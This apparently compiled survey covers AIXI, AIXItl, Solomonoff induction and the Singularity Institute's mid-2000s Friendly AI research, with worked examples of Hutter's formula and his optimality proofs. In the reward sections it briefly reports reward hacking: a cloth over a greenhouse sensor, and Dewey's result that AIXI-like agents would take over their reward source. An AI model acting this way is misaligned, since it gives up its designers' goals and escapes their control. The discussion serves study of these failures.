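# AIXI and Reflective Decision Theory in Friendly AI Research of the Mid-2000s

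## Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute's research plan

In the mid-2000s the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, wanted a mathematical theory of artificial agents exact enough to show, before anyone built the machine, that a self-improving AI would keep benevolent goals. Two lines of work served this aim. One was the study of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The other was the search for a reflective decision theory, a rule of choice for agents that can rewrite their own program, including the part that makes the choices.

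Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. According to MIRI's own history, its original goal was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. According to a note that Yudkowsky added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the founding, a private research team would pursue this goal by designing, in three stages, a "seed AI" that would then improve itself. Between 2000 and 2003, he came to see that a mind far more intelligent than ours would not necessarily follow human morality, and the Institute shifted most of its research to that problem. The shift was probably less sudden than it sounds. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the tax filings for 2000 to 2006 already gave the mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving"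 AI, and Yudkowsky released a first version of his treatise on Friendliness within nine months of the founding.

### What "Friendly" meant

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans about the real world in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns a system's actions and does not require it to have anything like the human instinct of friendship. It covers systems that have only just begun to plan as well as those far beyond the human level.

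Yudkowsky gives the example of a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side produces fewer accidents, and its programmers would not need to know in advance which side that is. Ideally, he wrote, the system would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

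He also ruled out meeting the definition by relying on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a solution would stop working as the AI improved. A solution should not depend on force either, because the cautious assumption is that nobody could restrain such a system. The remaining approach is to give the AI the right goals and make sure they survive while it rewrites itself. The Singularity Institute was still calling for "stable, beneficial goals" in its 2011 strategic plan.

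### The basic terms

A computer that waters a greenhouse can illustrate the terms used in the mathematical work. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, in this case the computer. The *environment* is whatever receives those actions and sends back observations, in this case the greenhouse with its pipes, plants and sensors. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. For example, every ten minutes the computer could open the valve for five minutes if the last two moisture readings were under 40 per cent, and otherwise keep it shut.

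A *reward* is a number that arrives with each observation, such as one point for every reading between 40 and 60 per cent. A *utility function* scores outcomes by how much the agent values them, for instance by the number of plants alive at the end of the summer. An agent can earn reward without raising utility, since a damp cloth over the sensor earns the reward but saves no plants. Because outcomes are usually uncertain, an agent with a utility function compares actions by their *expected utility*, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that opening the roof on a hot day has a 90 per cent chance of saving 20 plants and a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 to a storm. On average this gains 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13 plants, so an agent that maximises expected utility opens the roof.

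A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out. The watering rule above takes a few lines of code. Because a program is text, an agent with access to its own program can edit it, which is called *self-modification*. A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. For example, one could prove that the watering rule never opens the valve for more than thirty minutes in an hour, whatever the sensor reports, while a test would cover only the readings that were tried.

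### From design documents to mathematics

The Institute began with designs rather than proofs. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a design document of nearly 280 pages, Yudkowsky listed the parts that a benevolent goal system ought to have, including ethical injunctions, layered error detection and a hardware "flight recorder". A year later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) proposed an architecture for the whole mind, with five successive levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

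In the 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky openly attacked the kind of theory that the Institute would soon want. He complained of "physics envy" in AI, meaning the hope that one simple process will explain all of intelligence, as a few equations explain so much of physics. He argued that evolution builds minds as it builds bodies, from many specialised, interdependent parts. He thought the general theory of computation helps an AI designer about as little as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms helps someone build one. AIXI, which can be defined in a line or two, looks like a pure example of what he was criticising.

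By 2006 Yudkowsky had declared on his website that everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier was "completely obsolete". (The date comes from his entry for the chapter, which still lists the book containing it as expected in late 2006.) He still considered the five-level theory a decent hypothesis about the evolution of human intelligence, but no longer thought it useful for building an AI. His new programme was a formal theory of how a mind would modify itself precisely, including the part of itself that does the modifying. Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, identifies the missing piece as a reflective decision theory, one that could describe agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their source code. LessWrong's wiki entry *Reflective Decision Theory* says that an AI would need a reflectively consistent decision theory, one that agents using it would not choose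 to replace, if its friendly values were to last through its self-modifications.

The earlier and later positions are partly compatible. The bicycle argument is about building a system, which a definition of ideal behaviour does not do. A list of safety features has a different weakness, because it gives no way to show that the features will remain after the system has rewritten itself many times. Showing this requires a description of the agent precise enough for mathematical statements about it to be true or false.

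Few people worked on this. Marcello Herreshoff is the best documented of Yudkowsky's collaborators. He and Yudkowsky did the research behind *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which is about agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves. Participants in workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 refined that research. Peter de Blanc wrote a paper in 2011 on what happens to an agent's goals when its picture of the world changes, and *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) cites it on the same problem. Nick Hay's part is harder to establish. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has no entries for him, Herreshoff or de Blanc from 2000 to 2012.

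Ben Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's Director of Research in September 2007 (the Alignment Forum gives the year as 2008). He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out, and he co-edited the volume for which Yudkowsky wrote a chapter in 2002. But his own work focused on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad competence of a human mind. He ran Novamente, a company with its own AGI design, and in July 2008 the Institute and Novamente jointly backed OpenCog, the open-source AGI project he directed.

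The formal models came from researchers outside the Singularity Institute. Hutter developed AIXI, and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Shane Legg, then at the Swiss institute IDSIA, worked with Hutter on a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' informal definitions and turned the features these shared into one measure. An agent scores well by earning high reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

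### Research Area 1

The Singularity Institute set out its plan on a web page, *Research Areas* (2011). The year comes from a blog repost of 7 April 2011, but the text is older. It describes work from 2006 as finished, so it cannot be earlier than that. Its discussion of the open-source tools the Institute hoped to use does not mention OpenCog, which suggests but does not prove a date before July 2008.

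The plan had eight research areas, including a simulated world for testing an AI's ethical behaviour and programming languages that would let engineers prove their code correct. The first area, "Mathematical Theory of General Intelligence", was to use probability theory and algorithmic information theory to formalise general intelligence, "specifically ethical general intelligence". Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The plan lists Hutter, Schmidhuber and Legg, alongside the Institute's own team, as having done important work in this area, but it does not mention AIXI or the Gödel machine by name.

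The area had five topics, beginning with a mathematical statement of what "Friendly" means. Nobody can prove a theorem about the ethics of an AI without a formal notion of ethical behaviour, and the Institute admitted that finding one was a difficult research question. The 2001 definition illustrates the problem, since nobody can yet express "human-benefiting" formally enough to use it in a proof about a program. A related item in Research Area 3 was to formalise Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", his 2004 proposal for giving an AI a top-level goal that represents the collective desires of a population. The Institute wanted to know under what conditions such a goal exists, given how far people's beliefs diverge.

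The next topic was whether anyone can predict the behaviour of arbitrarily intelligent machines. In 2006 Legg had tried to use algorithmic information theory to prove that there are limits on guaranteeing ethical behaviour in future AIs. The Institute called the attempt interesting and "ultimately failed", and wanted to continue this line of research. A valid proof of this sort would have ruled out advance guarantees for at least some class of machines, perhaps the class that the Institute cared about. The failure of Legg's proof left open whether such guarantees are possible.

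The plan's work on defining general intelligence started from a 2006 paper by Legg and Hutter, which the Institute thought excellent but too far from practical testing. Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment, but a real system can be tested on only a finite number of tasks.

Reflective decision theory was fourth in the Institute's research plan. Ordinary statistical decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility. As the Institute put it, the theory "tells us little" about software that regularly decides to radically alter its own source code, because those decisions change the decision-maker itself.

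The last topic, which followed from this, was the conditions under which an AI's goal structure stays the same while the AI modifies itself. The Institute said that making goal preservation one of the AI's top-level goals is "clearly not enough", and that nobody had seriously investigated what else it would take. An agent may want to keep its goals and still misjudge what the next version of its code will do.

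### Why study an agent that nobody can build

AIXI needs more computing power than any machine can have, but researchers worried about real machines studied it, first because it is precisely defined. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) asked what it means to learn optimally in the real world. The closest thing to a definition they found was AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI rests. Because the definition is exact, they could identify exactly what is wrong with it: the environments that such an agent considers cannot contain another system as powerful as itself. The phrase "a very intelligent AI" is too vague for anyone to find such a specific fault in it. A later MIRI brochure, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, applies the same preference for precision to safety, and says that an equation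 defining general intelligence is better for this purpose than "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge".

The other reason concerns computing power. A real system can fail from several causes at once, often including a shortage of time or memory. If an agent has unlimited time and memory, any remaining failure comes from how the agent is defined, and a faster computer would not fix it.

Soares and Fallenstein made the case with the history of chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play the game, because a position does not determine the next move in the way that one step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to search the whole tree of moves and replies and work backwards from the final positions. No computer can build that tree, but the idea makes practical chess programs intelligible, and without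 it one could hardly justify confidence in their shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. They distinguished between knowing precisely what problem a system is meant to solve and knowing why a given practical system will solve it. Researchers can work on the first before practical systems exist, but the second has to wait for them.

They did not think testing could replace it. In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulated circuit with only the features that seemed relevant, and nobody would have learned that the solution was available.

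The argument from computing power shows that a problem which remains even with unlimited computing is not a hardware problem. The problems that disappear may still be harmful, because a real system with too little computing time may go wrong in ways that no ideal agent would. The comparison with chess also favors the theory slightly, since the rules of chess and the definition of checkmate were settled long before Shannon, whereas the Institute still lacked a formal statement of what a Friendly AI should achieve. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has come before theory in many cases, but claimed that certain insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

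The Singularity Institute itself raised a more practical doubt. It admitted in *Research Areas* that nobody had yet connected this mathematics with "pragmatic AGI designs", and it made that connection one of its major goals. A theorem about an ideal agent gives no assurance about a running program until someone has shown how the two are related. In the same plan, the Institute described design as "arguably the most critical component" of the path to AGI and made it the central focus of a second phase. Goertzel's own theoretical work also leaned towards design. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) looked for a definition of intelligence that he could apply to the design of AI and that would avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and excessive likeness to humans. He also disagreed with the Institute's arguments for the need for Friendly AI, as the Alignment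 Forum notes. Goertzel, the research director, therefore wanted the theory to help him build a mind, while Yudkowsky, the founder, wanted to use it to understand what a mind would do to itself once built.

Yudkowsky's side of the programme outlasted Goertzel's. From 2013 to 2018 MIRI concentrated on foundational mathematics, and Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda continued the old questions under new names. It placed AIXI's limits under "realistic world-models", and the problems of reflective decision theory under "decision theory" and "Vingean reflection", which is reliable reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. It also added logical uncertainty, tolerance of programmers' errors and the specification of values. In 2017 MIRI began to explore more engineering-heavy research because its leaders had come to fear that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. By 2020 they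 doubted that their existing research, or the field's, would produce useful results in time, and from 2023 the organisation moved much of its effort into public communication. It now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, its present term for what it once called Friendly AI. The research presented in MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), consists of six papers by its Technical Governance Team. In Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda and now MIRI's president, proposes that the United States and China track advanced chips as governments track fissile material.

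## How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI is a rule for choosing actions in an environment that the agent does not know. At every step, the agent considers all the programs that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives the shorter ones more weight, and takes the action that earns the most reward on average across them. Marcus Hutter introduced the idea in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He called the agent AIξ after the Greek letter xi, his symbol for the probabilities it uses, and "AIXI" spells out the letter. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gives the full treatment.

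Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), a shorter account, began as a 2003 technical report and appeared in a volume that Goertzel co-edited. Hutter starts by assuming unlimited computing power, and observes that AI would still not be trivial. Perfect chess would be easy, but driving a car would not, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver solves. He offers AIXI as such a statement for intelligent behaviour in general.

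### The loop of action, observation and reward

The agent and its environment interact in numbered steps, which Hutter calls cycles. In cycle *k*, the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment responds with an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ.

Hutter models both sides of this loop as Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries observations and rewards back. Each machine also has a private work tape for its own calculations. Hutter explains that rewards come from the environment because humans will eventually be part of it and want to dictate what counts as good.

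If the agent knows its environment, finding the best action is simple in principle. In a deterministic environment, it can compare every possible course of action and pick the one with the highest total reward. If chance plays a part but the agent knows the probabilities, it picks the one with the highest expected total. The agent has to count future rewards as well as the next one. In a series of chess games where only a win earns a point, an agent that cared only about its next reward would play very badly, because few moves earn a point.

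All this is ordinary decision theory, and Hutter did not claim it was new. He added a way to choose actions when the agent does not know the probabilities.

### The universal prior

Before it observes anything, the agent needs a probability for every environment it might be in. Hutter took these probabilities from Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who had worked out in 1964 how to predict a sequence of data without knowing what produces it.

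Solomonoff's method uses a universal Turing machine, which, like an ordinary computer, can run any program. If a fair coin flip determines each bit of the machine's program, the chance of getting one particular program of *n* bits is 2^−n, which is 1/8 for 3 bits and less than one in a trillion for 40 bits. The *universal prior* of a string of data is the chance that the machine's output starts with that string. It is the sum of the weights 2^−n of all the programs whose output starts that way.

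Hutter traces the universal prior to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and Ockham's razor favors the simplest. The prior keeps every program that fits and gives more weight to shorter ones, using length as the measure of simplicity.

*Solomonoff induction* is prediction with this prior. Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A short program can print the alternating pattern forever. A program that prints these eight digits and then breaks the pattern usually needs extra instructions for the break, so it is longer and has less weight. The next digit is therefore probably 0.

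Solomonoff's predictor also needs little data to learn. Its error at each step can be measured as (1 − p)², where p is the probability it gave to the digit that actually came next. For a sequence that some program generates, these errors add up to at most ½ ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest such program. If that program has 100 bits, the total over the whole infinite sequence is less than 35. Each time the predictor gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, it adds at least ¼ to the total, so this can happen at most 138 times.

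The prior also covers random environments. A program can include a list of coin-toss results in its code, which adds one bit per toss to its length. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible lists, and each gets 1/1,024 of the weight, the same as its probability with a fair coin.

A program's running time does not affect its weight, and this gives AIXI abilities that no real machine has. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. A program that finds them by trying every candidate is only a few lines long, but would take impossibly long to run. AIXI weights this program by its length alone, so Hutter wrote that decryption is easy for AIXI. He considered it a key insight of the theory to separate the data an agent needs from the computing time it needs.

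Hutter extended the method from prediction to action by letting the programs take the agent's actions as input. Each program *q* now represents a possible environment and outputs observations and rewards in response to those actions. Its weight is still 2 to the power of minus its length.

Learning then requires no separate procedure. After each cycle, the agent discards every program whose output differs from what it just received, and the remaining programs keep their weights relative to one another. For example, a program in which opening the greenhouse valve always raises the moisture reading is discarded the first time the agent opens the valve and a blocked pipe keeps the reading from rising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes such learning as narrowing down the class of environments that the agent could be in. The agent's predictions improve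 for the actions it takes, but Hutter noted that they need not improve in the same way for the actions it does not take. This is one reason results about Solomonoff's predictor do not simply carry over to AIXI.

### The formula

Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives the whole definition in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

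| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | The current cycle |
| m | The last cycle of the agent's lifetime |
| aₖ, oₖ, rₖ | The action, observation and reward of cycle k |
| q | A program that stands for a possible environment |
| U | The universal Turing machine that runs q |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | The condition that q, given these actions, outputs exactly these observations and rewards |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
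| Σ | A sum over all the possibilities written beneath it |
| max | The highest value that any choice of the action beneath it can give |
| arg max | The action that gives this highest value |
| := | "Is defined as" |

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a particular complete history, from cycle 1 to cycle *m*. The cycles before *k* have already happened, so programs that contradict them are excluded. The cycles from *k* onwards are hypothetical, and for these the sum gives the weight of each possible future. The square bracket contains the total reward of that future. Multiplying each future's reward by its weight and adding up the results gives an expected reward. The remaining weights do not add up to 1, but Hutter does not divide them by their total because this would change the value of every action by the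 same factor.

The alternating maxima and sums to the left are the look-ahead, a tree in which the agent chooses an action, the environment responds with an observation and a reward, and so on until cycle *m*. Working backwards from the end, the agent takes the best value at each of its own choices and the average at each of the environment's responses. Shannon's ideal chess player searches a similar tree, but it assumes that the opponent makes the best reply, whereas AIXI averages over the replies.

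With two actions and two possible responses, every cycle multiplies the number of branches in this tree by four, so ten cycles give more than a million. Hutter considered messages of about 65,000 bits, roughly the size of a small image, and a lifetime of around four billion cycles. Such an agent would almost never receive the same image twice. The formula therefore uses the complete history instead of assuming, as many learning algorithms do, that the agent will return to situations it has seen before.

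No computer could calculate AIXI's action exactly, even with unlimited time, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce the required output. A computer could produce better and better approximations, but there would be no way to tell how close they were. Hutter therefore also designed AIXItl, a computable version that limits the length and running time of the programs.

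### An example with three programs

Suppose that only three programs fit the history so far, and that the agent has two actions, *a* and *b*. (On a real universal machine infinitely many programs would fit.)

| Length of program | Weight | Share of total weight | Reward for *a* | Reward for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/7 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 2/7 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/7 | 0 | 1 |

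With one step left, *a* has an expected reward of 4/7 and *b* of 2/7 + 1/7 = 3/7. AIXI takes *a*, although two of the three programs reward *b*, because the shortest program outweighs the other two together.

With two steps left, the agent also has to consider what it will learn. If it starts with *a*, it receives 1 with probability 4/7. Only the 3-bit program then remains, so the agent takes *a* again and ends with 2. With probability 3/7 it receives 0 and discards the 3-bit program. Then *b* is certain to give 1, so the agent ends with 1. The expected total is 4/7 × 2 + 3/7 × 1 = 11/7. Starting with *b* gives 3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 1 = 10/7, so the agent again begins with *a*.

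The order of the maxima and sums matters here. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, its best plan would be *a* twice, worth 8/7. It gains the other 3/7 because it can switch to *b* after a disappointing first step.

If a third action, *c*, gives a reward of 0.6 under all three programs, the agent takes it when one step is left, since the expected reward of *a* is only 4/7, or about 0.57. With two steps left, taking *c* twice would yield 1.2, while trying *a* first is still worth 11/7, or about 1.57. The agent therefore gives up the better immediate reward to find out which program is right. The formula has no separate rule for exploration. AIXI experiments when the information is expected to increase later rewards by more than the immediate reward it gives up, which depends on the weights and on how many steps remain.

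### What Hutter fixes and what the agent learns

The formula determines every action once someone has chosen the sets of possible actions and observations, the part of the input that counts as reward, the horizon and the universal Turing machine.

The choice of machine matters because the same program can be short on one machine and long on another. The difference is limited. If a 10-bit program lets machine U imitate machine V, then anything written for V needs at most 10 more bits on U, and its weight falls by a factor of at most 1,024. Enough data will overcome a fixed factor like this when the task is only to predict, but an agent may do something irreversible before the data arrive. Hutter counted the machine among the "unimportant details", but later work, some of it his own, found that a perverse choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly.

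Hutter worried more about the horizon, which he called the only significant arbitrariness in the model. People rarely know in advance how long they will run a system. One alternative is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age, and he remarked that people of age *k* do not usually plan for much more than the next *k* years. Another is to give later rewards less weight, but the discount also has to be chosen.

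Removing the horizon can leave an agent with no reward at all. Hutter imagined an agent that earns *k*² days of holiday by working *k* days in a row, with one point of reward for each day off and none for work. If the agent lives for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would give it only about 73 days off. But an agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so even with perfect knowledge of the environment, it never stops working and its total reward is zero.

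AIXI has to learn everything else. In the 2012 survey, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot, like Honda's ASIMO, with AIXI for a brain. It would start with essentially no knowledge, would have to learn vision, language and limb control from scratch, and would need a teacher to keep it from running out of battery. Its designers could still give it knowledge, in almost any format, through its first few observations. AIXI's definition doesn't include logic either, and Hutter thought it would be very interesting to show that AIXI learns to reason logically when this helps it collect reward. The Gödel machine's design, by contrast, depends on formal proof from the start.

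### Reward as the only goal

AIXI maximises only the sum in the square bracket. The same formula would play chess, run a greenhouse or drive a car, and its designers could choose between these tasks only by changing the rewards it receives. The Institute wanted to prove things about "human-benefiting" action, but AIXI's definition has no place for such a goal, so its designers would have to express benevolence entirely through the rewards they send.

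This also means that AIXI is indifferent between two futures with the same rewards, such as a thriving greenhouse and a dead one with a damp cloth over the sensor. This indifference raises the question of whether AIXI would take control of its own reward. Hutter's own list of largely unexplored questions included whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers".

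### An agent outside its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses also leave out the agent. Each program *q* receives the actions as input and cannot affect how they are chosen, because it has no access to the work tape on which the agent calculates. *The Problem with AIXI*, a post on LessWrong, describes this as a barrier between the reasoner and the world, through which only "sensory bits and action bits" can pass. A program could describe a robot body that carries out the agent's commands, but not a blow to that body that changes how the agent thinks.

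The look-ahead depends on the same assumption. Each later maximum in the formula, up to cycle *m*, stands for a future choice, which the formula assumes the agent will make by the same rule. Programs influence the calculation only through observations and rewards, so a program can predict that all rewards will stop tomorrow, but not that someone will rewrite the agent tomorrow to maximise something else. AIXI therefore cannot represent an agent that edits its own code, the case that mattered most to Yudkowsky.

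Adding the agent to the list of hypotheses would not work either, because the hypotheses are programs and no program computes AIXI. *The problem with AIXI* also notes that the whole of AIXItl, the computable version, is missing from its own hypotheses. In 2012 Hutter left open whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of its own algorithm. AIXI's definition rules out an exact model but allows crude approximations.

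In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter suggested that one could also treat the agent's actions as uncertain data, with a universal prior over actions and observations together, so that the hypotheses would have to account for both. He mentioned this in a few lines as the one alternative that still seemed possible, but kept the definition in which the actions come from outside.

### AIXI-like agents

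Researchers often call an agent "AIXI-like" if it keeps AIXI's overall design but changes one part. That design combines a weighted set of hypotheses with a look-ahead that maximises an expected total. The LessWrong discussion *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, for instance, credits Daniel Dewey with showing in 2011 that AIXI-like agents will find and modify whatever generates their rewards. How widely such a result applies depends on which part of the design it relies on.

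Some variants change the prior. Hutter's AIζ averages over any chosen class of environments, with any chosen weights, and becomes AIXI when the class is wide enough. Hutter could prove more about the agent's performance for narrower classes. But narrowing the class doesn't change the reward, so Dewey's conclusion is just as worrying for these agents.

*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a LessWrong post, describes a version by the contributor Anja that maximises a single utility function over the entire sequence of actions and observations, instead of a sum of rewards. Arguments that rely on the reward channel do not apply to this agent without further work. Its hypotheses are still programs that receive actions and return observations, so the agent remains outside them.

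Bounded versions of AIXI try to make the calculation possible. For repeated games with two players and two moves each, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a computer can approximate AIXI by brute force. Hutter reported in 2012 that the most powerful approximation so far was MC-AIXI-CTW. It uses a technique from data compression to consider a much smaller class of environments, and it samples branches of the look-ahead tree instead of searching all of them. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without anyone telling it the rules. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, still presents the original AIXI as the "gold standard" for such programs. A program like MC-AIXI-CTW runs on a physical computer, which someone can switch off or alter, but its model of the world is still a model of what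 it receives after each action.

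## What AIXI's optimality proofs show, and the computable version

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter claimed to have strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In one sense AIXI is the best agent by definition, because no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This property, *Bayes-optimality*, does not establish how well AIXI does in the environment it actually faces, which may have a tiny weight in the prior.

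### Hutter's theorems

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter looked for stronger guarantees. He took an arbitrary list of environments, gave each a positive weight, and studied the agent that maximises its weighted average reward across the list. AIXI is the case where the list contains every computable environment. He assumed only that the real environment was on the list.

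Hutter proved that this agent is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much in every environment on the list and more in at least one. The proof is short. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average than the agent, because all the weights are positive, but the agent already has the highest possible average.

A policy might still gain a lot in some environments by giving up a little in another, so Hutter also proved a limit on these gains. If a rival policy earns less reward than AIXI in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most that loss multiplied by the first environment's weight and divided by the second's. Suppose the rival loses 0.001 in an environment with a 10-bit program. An environment with a 20-bit program has 1/1,024 of the weight, so the rival could gain up to 1.024 there. The limit therefore leaves little room to beat AIXI in simple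 environments but much more in complex ones.

Hutter's last result concerns learning. He called a policy *self-optimising* if, in every environment on the list, its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. He proved that if any policy can do this, the agent with the highest weighted average does it too, though it may take a very long time. If some policy's total reward falls short of the best possible by at most a certain amount in every environment, Hutter's bound on the weighted agent's shortfall is that amount divided by the weight of the real environment. For an environment with a 100-bit program, this makes the bound about 10³⁰ times larger.

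His example was the class of *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In these environments, the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy returns to every situation repeatedly. A self-optimising policy for a lifetime of *m* steps can act at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimate how the environment works, and then act on its estimates. In a lifetime of a million steps, it would act at random for about 10,000, or one per cent.

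The theorem does not apply to AIXI itself, because no policy can be self-optimising in every computable environment. Suppose an environment has two doors, and the left one leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever while the right one leads to 0 forever. In a second environment, the doors are swapped. Whichever door an agent takes first, it gets no reward in one of the two environments. Ergodic environments have no such doors, since the agent can always find its way back.

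### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence uses the same weighted average. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it for a policy π in a form equivalent to

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi$$

Here ν runs over all computable environments, K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and V is the expected total reward of π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with three programs and two steps, always taking *a* scores 8/64 and always taking *b* scores 6/64. Starting with *a* and switching after a disappointing reward scores 11/64.

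AIXI has the highest possible score only because the measure is the quantity that AIXI maximises, so the result gives no independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. The result also requires the agent and the measure to use the same universal Turing machine.

A program that only looks up answers, with no ability to learn, could score as almost as "intelligent" as AIXI. If later rewards count for less, the program can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by copying AIXI's actions from a stored table for long enough. With a discount of one per cent per step, everything after step 459 contributes less than one per cent of the total. The table would be impossibly large, and nobody has a general method for filling it in.

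The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Ockham's razor. Without the razor, there is no obvious reason to count success in an environment with a 10-bit program 1,024 times as much as success in one with a 20-bit program.

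### AIXItl

Hutter had already outlined AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, in his April 2000 report. The simplest approach would have been to keep AIXI's formula and admit only environment programs up to a certain length and running time. Hutter rejected this because the resulting agent is sure to beat only agents that also search the whole tree of possible futures, and a chess program that searches this way in a reasonable time plays very badly.

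AIXItl searches among policies instead of environments. Each candidate is a program of at most *l* bits that runs for at most *t* steps per cycle. It outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn from then on, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. This rule alone would give control to whichever program printed the largest number. Hutter therefore admitted only programs formally proven never to overestimate the expected reward of their own policy under the universal prior.

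The algorithm works as follows:

1. Write out every binary string of a chosen length and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard all programs longer than *l* bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history so far. If it gives no answer within *t* steps, set its estimate for this cycle to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.
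5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

Suppose program A estimates its future reward at 5 when the true expected value is 8, B estimates 6 when it is 6, and C estimates 100 when it is 1. C's estimate is too high to have a valid proof, so AIXItl excludes C. It then follows B, because B's estimate is higher than A's, although A would do better. More computing time reduces this problem, since Hutter showed that some programs have provable estimates as close as one likes to the best possible value.

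Hutter's optimality theorem for AIXItl shows that no program within the length and time limits, and with a short enough proof that its reward estimates are valid, ever gives a higher estimate than AIXItl. Because the theorem compares only provable estimates, it does not guarantee that AIXItl collects more reward than other programs. Hutter noted that a program might act well but need too long to justify its actions, or that its proof might be too long or not exist. Control can also pass from one program to another in every cycle, and a program may be bad at continuing what another began, as a chess player may be when taking over someone else's game.

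Each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* operations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶ when *l* = 100 and *t* = 1,000,000. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action, and a 100-bit program is only about as long as a twelve-letter word. Every additional bit doubles the time. The search for proofs in step 1 happens only once, but Hutter expected it to take much longer than all the later cycles combined, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

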